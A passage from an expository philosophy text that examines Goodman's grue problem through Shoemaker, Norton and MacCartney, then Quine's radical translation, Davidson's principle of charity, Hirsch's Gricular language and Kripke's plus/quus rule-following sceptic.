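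Whether this reply works against Mr. B depends on how far he has switched. If a seam has yielded only emeralds and he projects "stones from this seam are emerubies", he expects a ruby in 2041, and Warren's reply applies when the miner brings up another emerald. Mr. B could avoid this false prediction by replacing "from this seam" as well. His new predicate would be true of stones examined before t if they come from this seam, and of all other stones if they come from a ruby seam elsewhere. He would then expect rubies from the ruby seam, as Mr. A does. Each such replacement removes a false prediction along with a disagreement with Mr. A.

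Warren also objects to how sceptics often defend deviant interpretations. When someone cites a constraint on meaning to rule one out, the sceptic reinterprets the words that state the constraint. Warren thinks this usually misses the point, because the constraint concerns what speakers do, not what they say about it. Mr. B would make this mistake if he met Shoemaker's demand for an explanation by giving "explanation" a grue-like sense. But Mr. B can make his complaint about relevance with every word in its ordinary meaning, because it concerns the inferences that he and Mr. A each draw.

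### A science in grue-like terms

If Mr. B makes matching replacements throughout, he may end up with no disagreement at all. Norton explores this possibility by imagining the whole of science rewritten in grue-like terms. Any fact that seems to favour "green", such as its standing for a natural kind, then has a counterpart in the rewritten science that favours "grue". The two sciences consist of the same sentences with some words exchanged. Norton argues that they can describe different worlds only if a fact outside both makes the difference. Once the descriptions cover everything anyone can express, nobody could state that fact. He concludes that we have strong reason to regard them as one account in two notations.

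Norton found no simple way to exchange "green" and "grue" throughout physics, so he illustrates the point with another change. Suppose that at t every length and duration doubles and every mass halves. The speed of light and Planck's constant keep the same numerical values. The gravitational constant would quadruple and reveal the change, so Norton imagines a world without gravity. An emerald that used to reflect green light at 550 terahertz (trillion cycles a second) now reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz. But clocks run at half their old speed, and prisms and colour swatches have changed too, so no instrument detects any difference. One could equally say that the only change is that people now measure the world in smaller units.

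He considers the objection that "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" can't both be true. He replies that they can if each belongs to its own total description, just as an object can have size 1 in inches and size 2.54 in centimetres. This gives Shoemaker a simpler argument about one kind of complete switch, in which Mr. B has only exchanged words throughout his science. Mr. B is then like someone who has changed his units, and he follows the same policy as we do.

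Norton accepts that two descriptions can match and still describe different facts. For example, the formulas for the gravitational field of a mass and the electric field of a charge translate into each other, although masses attract and like charges repel. Whether two descriptions are equivalent depends on further facts, which in Mr. B's case include facts about Mr. B himself. A man who has merely swapped words will send red crystals to the laboratory after finding red glass, as Mr. A does. The Mr. B who sends green crystals learns about gems differently from Mr. A, even if they share all the same opinions about them.

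### The test case in arithmetic

MacCartney's undergraduate thesis applies Shoemaker's argument to numbers. An even number is gold, as before, if adding 6 to it gives the sum of two odd primes, and base if it doesn't. Let g be 10 to the power 1,000. A number is gase if it is gold and is not g, or if it is base and is g. In MacCartney's story nobody has checked g, so every number anyone has found to be gold is also gase. Alpha, the sensible mathematician, projects "gold", and his rival Beta projects "gase".

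To copy Shoemaker's argument, MacCartney needs a sign of goldness that could mislead, as a stone's look could mislead about its colour. Checking pairs of primes doesn't qualify, because a number that passes this check is obviously gold, and nobody supports that by induction. He bases a suitable sign on the unproved conjecture that no odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its divisors other than itself. He calls an even number open if the next number is not perfect. A number passes his "opengold" test if it is gold or not open. If the conjecture is true, the test picks out exactly the gold numbers.

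The argument against a partial switch then works. Beta expects g to be open, like every even number so far, and therefore to pass the test as they did. He also expects numbers that pass the test to be gold. So he must conclude that g is gold, which contradicts his projection of "gase".

Beta might escape by denying that g is open. But the argument can also be made with other well-supported conjectures, so he would have to make g an exception to each of them. MacCartney shows that he can't do this consistently. Euler conjectured that every number in the series 19, 27, 35 and so on is the sum of a square and twice a prime. MacCartney pairs the even numbers with this series so that g is matched with 19, which is 9 plus twice 5. Beta has to admit that g fits the conjecture on this pairing, so the argument can be made again.

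For a complete switch, MacCartney divides the gold numbers into two kinds. A number is fine if the number plus 6 can be written as a sum of two odd primes in an even number of ways, and crude if the number of ways is odd. So 4 is fine, because 10 is both 3 + 7 and 5 + 5, while 0 is crude, because 6 is only 3 + 3. Beta projects "fude", which applies to fine numbers among those already checked and to crude numbers in some unchecked set S. He recognises fine and crude numbers by the fallible signs of being fine-like and crude-like. A number is fine-like if it is fine or not open, and crude-like if it is crude or not open.

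The charge of irrelevance would be that Beta infers "crude-like numbers in S are crude" from "fine-like numbers outside S are fine". MacCartney replies that the premise is relevant because it is equivalent to the claim that numbers outside S that are not fine are open. The numbers 0, 2, 6, 16 and 18 are not fine and are all open, so they support the conjecture that every even number is open, which implies that crude-like numbers in S are crude. Alpha therefore has to accept Beta's ground as good.

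MacCartney concludes that Beta has a coherent policy of projecting "fude". He adds that Beta and Alpha would accept all the same generalisations in this story, so he has not shown that they make different predictions. Their opinions match much as Mr. A's and Mr. B's opinions about gems do.

MacCartney further explains the failure by pointing out that Shoemaker's argument works only if people rely on contingent evidential generalisations when they describe what they find. Mathematicians normally find out whether a number is gold by checking the primes, without needing an opengold test. Beta could predict that g is base, do the calculation, agree with Alpha that it is gold and admit his mistake. Shoemaker's argument doesn't show that such a policy is incoherent. MacCartney doesn't claim to have proved that it is coherent, and he suspects that a proof of its incoherence would amount to a proof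 of Goldbach's conjecture.

This contrast between stones and numbers is less sharp in practice, because Beta would need a computer to check a number of a thousand digits. The computer has reported "gold" for every even number he has tried, and he believes its reports are reliable. He should therefore expect it to report "gold" for g and the report to be true, which again contradicts his projection of "gase". MacCartney avoids this by treating "passes the test" as a statement about the number rather than a report of a calculation. That is reasonable in the philosophy of mathematics, but an interpreter has to work from what Beta does with the computer, and Shoemaker's point about contingent generalisations still applies to that.

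### From evidence to intelligibility

At the end of his article, Shoemaker moves beyond the case of Mr. B. He hopes to have shown that "nothing that could happen would be good evidence" that someone else had adopted such a policy. He then asks whether we can intelligibly contemplate adopting one ourselves, and says it seems to him that we can't.

The laboratory test casts doubt on the premise, but even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. It would follow if we added the verification principle, which holds that a claim is empty if nothing could count as evidence for it. That principle is hard to defend in general. We seem to understand the idea that some past event left no trace of any kind, although we could never find evidence that a particular event of that sort had happened. In the terms used for the stranger's word "vell", a lack of evidence shows that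 a question is underdetermined, but not that it has no answer or makes no sense.

Norton gives an example of what more it might take. He imagines emeralds carved as left hands, right hands or plain spheres. Ordinarily one could carry a glove from one carved hand to another to see whether they match. He then puts each emerald in a separate space, with no connection to the others and no law of nature that distinguishes left from right. Norton stresses that there is then no fact about whether two carved hands in different spaces match, not just no way to check. "All emeralds are right-handed" and its grue-like rival both amount only to the claim that no emerald is a sphere. A defender of Shoemaker would similarly have to show that no fact about Mr. B could make it true that he projects "emeruby", but the way he responds to fakes looks like such a fact.

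The argument also moves from a premise about somebody else to a conclusion about us. People usually know what they expect without gathering evidence about themselves. A woman who expects rain doesn't learn this by noticing that she has picked up an umbrella. Even if Mr. A could never tell that Mr. B projects "emeruby", Mr. B might know it, and we might understand what it would be like to be him. Shoemaker would need to argue that a person can't have such expectations unless others could in principle recognise them.

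Perhaps Shoemaker is making the more practical point that someone who projects "green" could have no reason of her own to switch. She can't decide to expect blue emeralds because of the green ones she has seen, since by her present standards they are a reason to expect green ones. This is plausible, but it describes something she can't do, and people often understand beliefs they couldn't bring themselves to hold. It also doesn't answer part of the worry about Goodman's theory. Even if no one can choose to project "grue" for a reason, people might still come to project it through upbringing or brain damage.

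MacCartney ends by reversing the argument. If a stranger who says "gase" might mean gold whatever definition he gives, then one who says "gold" might mean gase. MacCartney asks, "Are we prejudiced in his favor just by the sound of his words?" Mr. A likewise assumes that his neighbours mean emerald by "emerald". By Shoemaker's standard he is entitled to this assumption, because it explains why they apply the word to emeralds and makes their grounds for doing so relevant. But Mr. A judges relevance by how he himself reasons, and supposes that his neighbours reason much as he does. An interpreter who meets a complete stranger has to decide whether to make the same assumption.

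## How Quine and Davidson say a stranger's words are interpreted

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who arrives among people whom no outsider has met and whose language resembles no other. Unlike Mr. A, who could assume that his neighbours spoke English, the linguist has no shared language to start from. Quine called the linguist's task radical translation and asked how much of the finished dictionary would rest on evidence.

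### "Gavagai"

In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Look, a rabbit" as a provisional translation of the whole remark. Waiting for further remarks would be slow, so he starts asking "Gavagai?" himself in different situations. People reply "Evet" or "Yok", and to use their answers he has to know which word means yes. He can find out by repeating back to people what they have just said unprompted. If they usually answer "Evet", that is probably the word for yes.

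The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a speaker, is the set of stimulations that would prompt him to assent if someone asked him the sentence. The negative stimulus meaning is the set that would prompt him to dissent, and the two together make up the sentence's stimulus meaning. Quine refers to stimulations, the patterns of light and sound that reach the senses, rather than objects because a convincing toy rabbit would prompt assent just as a real one would. The linguist looks for an English sentence that he himself would accept and reject under the same stimulations as the speaker.

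The match is rough, because people bring background knowledge to what they see. The locals may know of a fly that stays close to rabbits, and answer "Evet" when they glimpse the fly, even though the linguist has noticed nothing. Quine calls a sentence an observation sentence if such knowledge makes little difference to the answers. The linguist can also identify some logical words from assent and dissent. If adding a certain syllable to a sentence regularly reverses the locals' answers, the syllable probably means "not".

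So far he has matched only whole sentences. To write a dictionary, he has to divide the sentences into words and match those with English words, and Quine argues that the evidence allows more than one way to do this. The word "gavagai" might be true of rabbits. It might also be true of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or of rabbit stages, which are short stretches of a rabbit's life. Anyone who sees or points at a rabbit also sees or points at some of its parts and one of its stages.

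The linguist cannot settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a rabbit part by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. An "Evet" would seem to favour rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts, but he can ask the question only if he has already translated "is the same as". Someone who takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part can translate that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as", and the answer fits his translation equally well.

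Such adjustments may not always be available. The British philosopher Gareth Evans raised a difficulty of this kind in 1975. Suppose the locals refuse to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" were true of rabbit parts, the foot would be a white gavagai. The rival translator can reply that "white" means "part of a white animal", but the locals use the same word for chalk and clouds, so his dictionary entry for it becomes more and more complicated. Quine could admit the complication and still ask why the simpler dictionary should be the true one.

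In practice the linguist will translate "gavagai" as "rabbit". Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, speaks of "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds", and the linguist can sensibly guess that the locals share it. Quine claims that this guess makes the work easier, but that no further fact makes it right or wrong. In his view, the reference of "gavagai" is indeterminate, and no amount of extra evidence about the locals would settle it.

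### Moving every word's reference at once

The rabbit case relies on rabbits, their parts and their stages being present together. A more general argument doesn't need this and only rearranges objects. Suppose the stranger who says "vell" and "tor" has named three stones. "Ik" names an emerald on her table, "Ob" names the sapphire next to it, and "Um" names a green emerald still in the rock, which nobody will examine before t. On the ordinary reading, "vell" means green and "tor" means blue.

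The stones can be arranged in a circle so that the successor of the table emerald is the sapphire, the successor of the sapphire is the buried emerald, and the successor of the buried emerald is the table emerald. On the successor reading, each name refers to the successor of the stone it ordinarily names, so "Ik", which ordinarily names the table emerald, refers to the sapphire. "Vell" is true of successors of green things, which are the sapphire and the table emerald. "Tor" is true of successors of blue things, and the only one is the buried emerald.

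A grue-like reading leaves the names where they were and takes "vell" to mean grue and "tor" to mean bleen.

| Her sentence | Ordinary reading | Successor reading | Grue-like reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ik is vell" | True | True | True |
| "Ik is tor" | False | False | False |
| "Ob is vell" | False | False | False |
| "Ob is tor" | True | True | True |
| "Um is vell" | True | True | False |
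| "Um is tor" | False | False | True |

The successor reading agrees with the ordinary one in every row because of how it is constructed. If a name ordinarily refers to x, it now refers to s(x), the successor of x, and if a predicate is ordinarily true of x, it is now true of s(x). No two stones share a successor, so a predicate is true of s(x) on the successor reading exactly when it is true of x on the ordinary one. Each simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value.

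"Everything is vell" keeps its truth value too, because each stone is the successor of exactly one stone, so checking them all means checking the same three cases in a different order. For a relation such as "heavier than", one shifts both members of each pair. Sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" get their truth values from simpler sentences, so they don't change either. The proof works for any number of objects and any rearrangement that sends each object to a different one.

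On the successor reading, "Um is vell" means that the table emerald is the successor of a green thing. The table emerald's predecessor is the buried stone, so the sentence is true if the buried stone is green and would have been false if that stone had been blue. The ordinary reading gives the same result. This match depends on defining "vell" as "successor of a green thing". If "vell" were defined by a list of the sapphire and the table emerald, the successor reading would fit the actual facts but could fail if the facts had been different. On either reading, an interpreter will take the stranger to expect a green stone and to order a ring that suits one.

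If the interpreter chooses the grue-like reading, he will take her to expect a blue stone. Since he expects a green one, he must think she is wrong about a stone in the ground, and in 2041 a miner can show which of them is right. Only the grue-like reading creates a disagreement about the world, and it does so because her other words keep their usual meanings. If he also reinterpreted everything else she says to compensate, he could end up with the kind of wholesale rewording that Norton describes, and the disagreement would disappear.

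Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, examines how such rearrangements affect interpretationism, the view that the best theory of a language fixes what its words mean. If two equally good theories assign different objects to a name, there seems to be no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Williams doesn't think the problem arises for every account of meaning. For example, someone who holds that a name refers to whatever has the right causal connection with its use will reject the successor reading.

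Bennett (1985) reports that Davidson agreed with Quine that the reference of our terms and predicates is unavoidably indeterminate, but did not agree that what exists must therefore be relative to something. The interpreter has to choose what they refer to, perhaps arbitrarily. Davidson could accept this because his method tests an interpretation by what it implies about whole sentences.

### Davidson's method

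Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes Davidson as asking what knowledge would be enough for understanding another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without presupposing it. Davidson's answer to the first part is a theory of truth of the kind that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski developed for formal languages. It has a short list of axioms. For the stranger they might include:

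- "Ik" refers to the emerald on the table.
- "Vell" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- A sentence that joins a name to a predicate with "is" is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.

One can derive from these that "Ik is vell" is true if and only if the emerald on the table is green. Davidson called such results T-sentences, and a complete theory yields one for every sentence of the language. This explains how a speaker with a finite memory can understand sentences she has never heard. As Williams puts Davidson's idea, she can store a small range of information and work out its consequences.

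The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, concede that holding a sentence true is already a semantic attitude, since it concerns words and their truth. But an interpreter can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth she takes it to express. For example, a visitor to a foreign parliament can tell that a speaker believes what he is saying without understanding it.

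In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson gives the example of Kurt, who holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, when it is raining near him. Many such cases, from Kurt and people who speak as he does, support a generalisation: a German speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near him then. This generalisation supports a T-sentence, which states that "Es regnet" is true, when someone says it, if and only if it is raining nearby. The generalisation has exceptions, since Kurt may mistake a neighbour's garden hose for rain. Because the T-sentence is only about the weather, the interpreter must be prepared to say that Kurt is sometimes wrong about it.

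If the stranger holds "Um is vell" true, she does so partly because of what she means by it and partly because of what she believes about the buried stone. The interpreter could work out her meaning from her belief, or the reverse, but he begins knowing neither.

In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson compares this with a problem in the theory of decisions. What a person chooses depends on how likely she thinks various outcomes are and on how much she wants them, and an observer sees only the choice. Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, found a way in. Offer someone two gambles:

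- If it rains she gets $1,000, and if it doesn't she gets a kick.
- If it rains she gets a kick, and if it doesn't she gets $1,000.

Let p be how probable she thinks rain is, and let m and k be the values she places on the money and the kick. If she is indifferent between the gambles, then pm + (1 − p)k = pk + (1 − p)m, which simplifies to (2p − 1)(m − k) = 0. She prefers money to kicks, so m − k isn't zero and p must be one half. The observer now knows one of her probabilities without having measured how strongly she wants anything. He can use it to build a scale for her desires. For instance, if she values a prize as much as an even chance of the money or the kick, its value to her is midway between m and k.

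The calculation assumes that she is consistent, meaning that her choices follow her expectations and values according to a rule. Davidson's interpreter also needs an assumption, the principle of charity. He supposes, as far as he can, that the stranger believes what he would take to be true in her situation. Holding her beliefs fixed in this way, he works out what her words mean.

The 1973 paper describes three stages of interpretation. The interpreter first tries to read the logic he knows into the new language, finding devices for "not", "and" and "all" and deciding which expressions are predicates and which are names. He then turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which speakers accept or reject depending on their surroundings. He ends with the sentences on which speakers disagree, or whose acceptance doesn't vary with anything he can observe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald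 Davidson* divides charity into two principles, coherence and correspondence. Coherence is the principle that the interpreter should look for logical consistency in the stranger's thought, and it matters most in the first stage. Correspondence is the principle that he should take her to be responding to the same features of the world as he would, and it matters most in the second.

Whether these materials are enough is controversial. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that the radical interpreter can't reach his goal given the limits on his data. One difficulty is that "Ik is vell" is true if and only if the emerald on the table is green, but also if and only if the emerald is green and seven is a prime number. The second statement is just as true as the first, but nobody would offer it as what the stranger means. Davidson answered that a T-sentence must come from a theory that works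 for the whole language and supports claims about cases that haven't arisen. This rules out many freak theories, but not the one that mentions seven, because seven would have been prime whatever had happened. To rule that one out, the interpreter has to rely on the simplicity of the axioms.

### Emeralds and roses

Davidson had considered grue-like predicates some years earlier, in "Emeroses by Other Names" (1966). An emerose is either an emerald examined before t or a rose not examined before t. A thing is gred if it is either green and examined before t or red and not examined before t. "All emeroses are gred" is then true if all emeralds are green and all roses are red.

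On Goodman's theory, whether a generalisation is lawlike depends mainly on how well entrenched each of its predicates is, and both of these predicates are very poorly entrenched. Davidson suspected that the generalisation was still lawlike, because lawlikeness depends on how well the two predicates suit each other. He later said the same of "all emerires are grue", which Shoemaker treats as true but not projectible. Davidson thought that "grue" suits emerires, though it does not suit emeralds.

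Goodman replied that green emeralds examined before t don't confirm that all emeroses are gred. Davidson saw two ways to take this. Goodman may mean that a green emerald is no evidence about the colour of roses after t. But the emeralds examined so far are also gred emeroses, and one could equally ask how gred emeroses are evidence about the colour of later emeralds. The argument would therefore count against "all emeralds are green" too.

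Alternatively, what confirms a generalisation is a statement, such as "this is a gred emerose". Goodman himself had said that instances are statements. On this view, the observation that an emerald is green doesn't settle what that statement would support. Davidson imagines a man who can make the statement without working it out from the date and the colour green. The man knows that the chemistry of his eye will change at t, so that red things will look green to him afterwards. He can therefore tell by looking that something is gred, whether or not he knows the time.

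The example is ingenious, but it works only when he first examines a thing. After t, green things must not look green to him, or he would mistake a newly found green stone for a gred one. But then the emeralds he examined years ago will also stop looking green, although they are still gred. He would have to remember which ones he had already seen, so he relies on a record as well as his eyes, like Mr. B with his tray of rubies.

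The paper implies that an interpreter can't dismiss a grue-like translation of a word just because the predicate is odd. He has to see what the speaker combines it with. A stranger who calls emeralds "vell" until t and roses "vell" from then on may have a word for gred and be making excellent predictions with it.

### Whether charity gives Shoemaker's result

Suppose that, before t, the interpreter has to decide whether "vell" means green or grue. Charity towards what the speaker says about the stones in front of her doesn't help, because both readings make every such remark true. But the readings differ when she says "Um is vell". If "vell" means green, she believes that the buried emerald is green, and the interpreter agrees. If it means grue, she believes that the emerald is blue, which he thinks is false, and her only evidence is a long series of green emeralds. Charity therefore favours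 "green", because that reading makes her belief reasonable and, as far as he can tell, true. Shoemaker reached the same conclusion about Mr. B by asking which translation best explains Mr. B's use of the word.

But under the principle of charity, this verdict depends on what colour the interpreter expects the stone to be. An interpreter who himself projected "grue" would expect the buried stone to be blue. Applying charity, he would take the stranger to mean grue when she says "Um is vell", because he would then think she was right.

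Charity also gives less than Shoemaker wanted. It requires agreement on the whole, and Davidson always allowed for mistakes that an interpreter can explain. The stranger might, for example, order a ring to suit a blue stone because a teacher she trusts once told her that all the emeralds still in the ground are blue. It would be absurd to make this one belief true by retranslating her word for blue, when the usual translation works well for the sky. The American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that an interpreter should look for beliefs that connect with each other and with the world much as his own do, even where that makes the speaker wrong. On this version of charity, the stranger has a false belief that anyone with her teacher might have had. She still isn't projecting "grue", because her expectation comes from the teacher and not from the emeralds she has seen.

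In the case of a complete switch, charity counts against Shoemaker. Only the definition of "emeruby" makes Mr. B right about new stones both before and after t, so charity favours taking him at his word. The only drawback is that Mr. A must credit him with reasoning from emeralds to rubies, which Mr. A finds bizarre. An interpreter who cares about true beliefs will accept this, especially if Mr. B sends the wrong crystals to the laboratory. Charity can therefore rule out Mr. B's policy only if Mr. A treats agreement about what is evidence for what as far more important than agreement about what is true. Davidson's principle requires both kinds of agreement but contains no rule for weighing them.

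### A language without "green" or "circular"

Hirsch (1993), in *Dividing reality*, asks why it seems reasonable for words to divide up the world as ours do. One of his invented languages, Gricular, is a useful test for charity because its words are strange and yet none of them mentions a time. As Heller (1996), in *Practically Strange*, explains in a review of the book, Gricular has no word for all and only the green things and none for all and only the circular ones. It has these words instead:

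| Object | "Gricular" (green or circular) | "Grincular" (green or not circular) | "Ngricular" (circular or not green) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green disc | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green square | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red disc | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red square | No | Yes | Yes |

A speaker of Gricular can say that something is green by calling it both gricular and grincular, since only green objects have "yes" in both columns. To say that it is circular, she calls it gricular and ngricular. Heller notes that Gricular and English can express the same things.

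An interpreter could learn Gricular with a box of coloured shapes. If he translated "gricular" as "green", the speaker would seem wrong about every red disc, and if he translated it as "circular", she would seem wrong about green squares. "Green or circular" makes her right every time. Charity leads him to this strange translation, so it doesn't require a stranger's vocabulary to match his own. Gricular also differs from the successor reading of "Ik" and "Um", where two translations fit one speaker equally well, because here a single translation fits best, though it is clumsy.

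The vocabulary doesn't determine how she learns from experience. Suppose she has drawn fifty tiles from a bag, all green squares. The interpreter tells her, truthfully, that the next tile isn't green, and asks whether it will be a disc or a square. He would say square, because all the others were. If she projects the compound phrase that means "not circular", she will agree with him. But she might group her evidence only by the three single words. Every tile so far was both gricular and grincular. A tile that isn't green will be only one of these, gricular if it is a disc and grincular if it is a square. It will also be ngricular whatever its shape, and none of the earlier tiles were. Grouped this way, her evidence doesn't favour either shape.

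She would bet at even odds where he would bet heavily on a square. Their bets would show that they differ in projective policy, even though they can state exactly the same facts. This supports the suspicion that Shoemaker went too far in denying that behaviour could ever reveal an unusual policy.

Most readers feel that people who talk this way must be unreasonable. According to Heller, Hirsch examines many proposals for saying what is wrong with such languages, rejects every one, and comes close to concluding that they are as reasonable as English, though he finds this hard to accept. Hirsch thinks the most promising response appeals to the structure of finely distinguished propositions and to the dependence of some concepts on others. Perhaps nobody could grasp "gricular" without first grasping "green". If so, an interpreter would have a reason to credit the stranger with thoughts about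 green even though she has no single word for it.

### Whose standards

A common objection to charity is that it imposes the interpreter's own standards on everyone he meets. If he must find the stranger largely right by those standards, he seems bound to conclude that she thinks as he does. An anthropologist who worked this way would be a poor one, and he would miss exactly the kind of people we imagine when we consider Goodman's riddle.

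Davidson replied that charity is a condition of interpreting anyone, not a generous guess about other people's intelligence that might turn out to be mistaken. He argued that if no reading of a creature's noises and movements makes its beliefs mostly consistent and true by our standards, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. People can disagree only if they also agree about a good deal. The stranger can be wrong about the colour of the buried emerald only if she has a stone in mind, and if she had hardly any true beliefs about emeralds, rock or colour, it would be hard to say what she was wrong about.

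Davidson's argument is convincing against the idea of a speaker who is wrong about everything. It is much weaker against someone who projects "grue", because until t she agrees with the interpreter about the colour of every stone examined. She can agree as much as the argument requires and still hold her odd expectation.

The reply also infers what the creature thinks from what an interpreter could find out, and Shoemaker needed a similar step to get from evidence to intelligibility. Davidson defended the step more fully. He thought that an observer must in principle be able to recover meaning, because people learn their first language from what others say and do in plain view. This is a reason to think that what a speaker means can't be hidden from every possible interpreter, but it is weaker support for the claim that it can't be hidden from us, with our senses and habits of induction.

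Davidson expected several interpretations to survive any amount of evidence, and this didn't trouble him. In the 1974 paper he compares them to the different sets of numbers that can record a person's desires. If 1, 2 and 3 capture how her values for three prizes compare, then −17, −2 and +13 do so equally well, since the middle prize is still halfway between the other two. On his view, the choice between surviving interpretations likewise marks no real difference. This fits the ordinary and successor readings of "Um is vell" well, but not the ordinary and grue-like readings, because an interpreter using one of those will expect a green stone to please the stranger, while an interpreter using the other will expect it to astonish her.

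Two interpreters can both follow charity and produce different dictionaries if one expects the buried emerald to be green and the other expects it to be blue. Suppose the stone is dug up in 2041 and is green, and the stranger looks at it and says "vell". The second interpreter also sees that it is green, but his dictionary now implies that she is wrong about a stone in her hand. Charity, applied by his own standards, therefore requires him to change the dictionary. He may choose a later date for t, and his dictionary will then again fit everything she has said. The two interpreters will continue to disagree about what she means for as long as they disagree about the colour of stones not yet dug up.

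## Kripke's sceptic and change of meaning under constant usage

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which grew out of lectures he first gave in 1976, the American philosopher Saul Kripke challenged the assumption that speakers must know what they mean by their own words. The book's sceptic questions a speaker about her own words, so the argument also bears on whether the stranger could settle the dispute between the two outsiders interpreting "vell". Kripke doesn't endorse the argument, and he is cautious about attributing it to Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes his description of it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him".

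### The new sum

Everyone has done only finitely many additions, so for each of us there are numbers larger than any we have added. Kripke supposes for convenience that 57 is such a number. A woman who has only added numbers smaller than 57 now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125.

The sceptic doesn't question her arithmetic. He questions whether she should say "125" if she wants to use "plus" as she meant it in the past. Kripke calls this the "metalinguistic" sense of the question, in a passage that *Meaning and Rule-Following* quotes. Perhaps, the sceptic suggests, she always used the word for another function, quus, which Kripke writes as ⊕:

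- x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57.
- x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise.

Plus and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. They differ when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more, as with 68 and 57 or 3 and 60. None of her earlier problems contained a number that large, so all her correct answers were correct for both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer "5" for 68 and 57. On this hypothesis she says "125" only because something, perhaps a drug, has made her misinterpret her own earlier usage.

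Kripke agrees that it would be crazy to believe this, and that it is no doubt false. But if so, some fact about her past should make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. She can't reply that she once told herself to answer "125" to this problem, because she had never thought about the problem. She will want to say that she is applying the same function as before. "But who is to say what function this was?" Kripke asks, in a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

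The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If she meant plus by "+", some fact about her made it true that she meant plus and not quus.
2. That fact must also determine what she ought to answer to problems she had never considered. Otherwise her "125" is a leap in the dark.
3. Her past answers are not such a fact, because they fit both functions.
4. The rules she gave herself are not such a fact, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words in them.
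5. Nothing else about her mind, her dispositions or her social surroundings is such a fact either.
6. So there is no fact that she meant plus.
7. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word. So there is no fact about what anyone means by anything.

Kripke lets the speaker cite any kind of fact to show that she meant plus rather than quus, including anything in her own mind, whereas Quine's linguist had to rely on what he could observe. Kripke says that even an omniscient God could not find such a fact. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (Miller 2024) defends the usual view that God is only a dramatic device here. If someone with access to every fact still couldn't tell whether she meant plus or quus, there is no fact about which she meant. The sceptic therefore starts from underdetermination but argues for indeterminacy.

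Hannah Ginsborg, whose reading Miller opposes, thinks knowledge plays a larger part in the argument, which she compares to Descartes's doubt about whether he is awake. On her reading, the sceptic first undermines the woman's claim to know that she meant plus, and with it her claim to know that she ought to say "125". The sceptic then adds the premise that to mean something by an expression, a person must know how she ought to use it to accord with her previous uses, and concludes that the woman means nothing by "+". Someone who rejects this premise can admit that the woman doesn't know what she meant and still hold that she meant something. Kripke's remarks about God fit Miller's version better, since they concern what there is to know and not what the woman can justify.

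### Rules for interpreting rules

The woman's most natural reply is that she followed a rule and didn't just generalise from examples. To add two numbers, she would count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. Anyone who follows this rule with 68 and 57 marbles gets 125.

Kripke's sceptic replies that she has also used "count" only finitely many times. Perhaps she meant quount by it. To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone formed it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. In the past, quounting always gave the same results as counting, and the rule "push the heaps together and count" yields quus if "count" means quount.

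She could instead cite a law of arithmetic: for every x and y, x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. This seems to rule out quus. If x is 2 and y is 55, quus gives 58 on the left (2 ⊕ 56) but 5 on the right (57 ⊕ 1). The sceptic answers that she has applied the law only to small numbers, and that if by "every" she meant "every number below 28", the law is true of quus as well.

The sceptic can make the same move against any rule she offers. A rule for using "count" or "every" contains further words, which she has also used only finitely many times. MacCartney, who makes the argument about the word "gold", quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "Explanations come to an end somewhere."

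Warren complained that sceptics reinterpret the statement of a constraint on meaning, when the constraint is about what speakers do. His complaint is less damaging to the sceptic here, because the speaker is offering words as the fact that fixed her meaning, and words do need interpreting. But she might say that she never relied on the word "count". She just counted, and would have gone on counting whatever the size of the heaps. The sceptic then needs a different reply, because she is appealing to her dispositions.

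### What else might settle it

In *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, Kowalenko lists the kinds of fact that Kripke considers as candidates for fixing what a speaker means by a symbol. Besides her past use, rules and dispositions, they include what she felt or pictured when she used the symbol, and which hypothesis about her meaning is simplest. According to Kowalenko, Kripke raises one or both of two objections to each candidate. The first is that meaning has consequences for how she ought to use a word, as well as for how she does or will use it. The second is that it has infinitely many of these consequences, one for every possible sum.

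Feelings don't seem able to meet this standard. If she had a special kind of headache whenever she thought of the plus sign, she still couldn't tell from it whether to answer "125" or "5". A mental picture has more content, but she could apply it in more than one way.

Simplicity looks more promising, since plus is simpler than quus. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about. A detective may prefer the simplest account of a burglary because somebody did break in, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what the speaker means. This reply is fair against someone who treats simplicity as a guide to a hidden fact, but it wouldn't work against someone who held that simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation correct.

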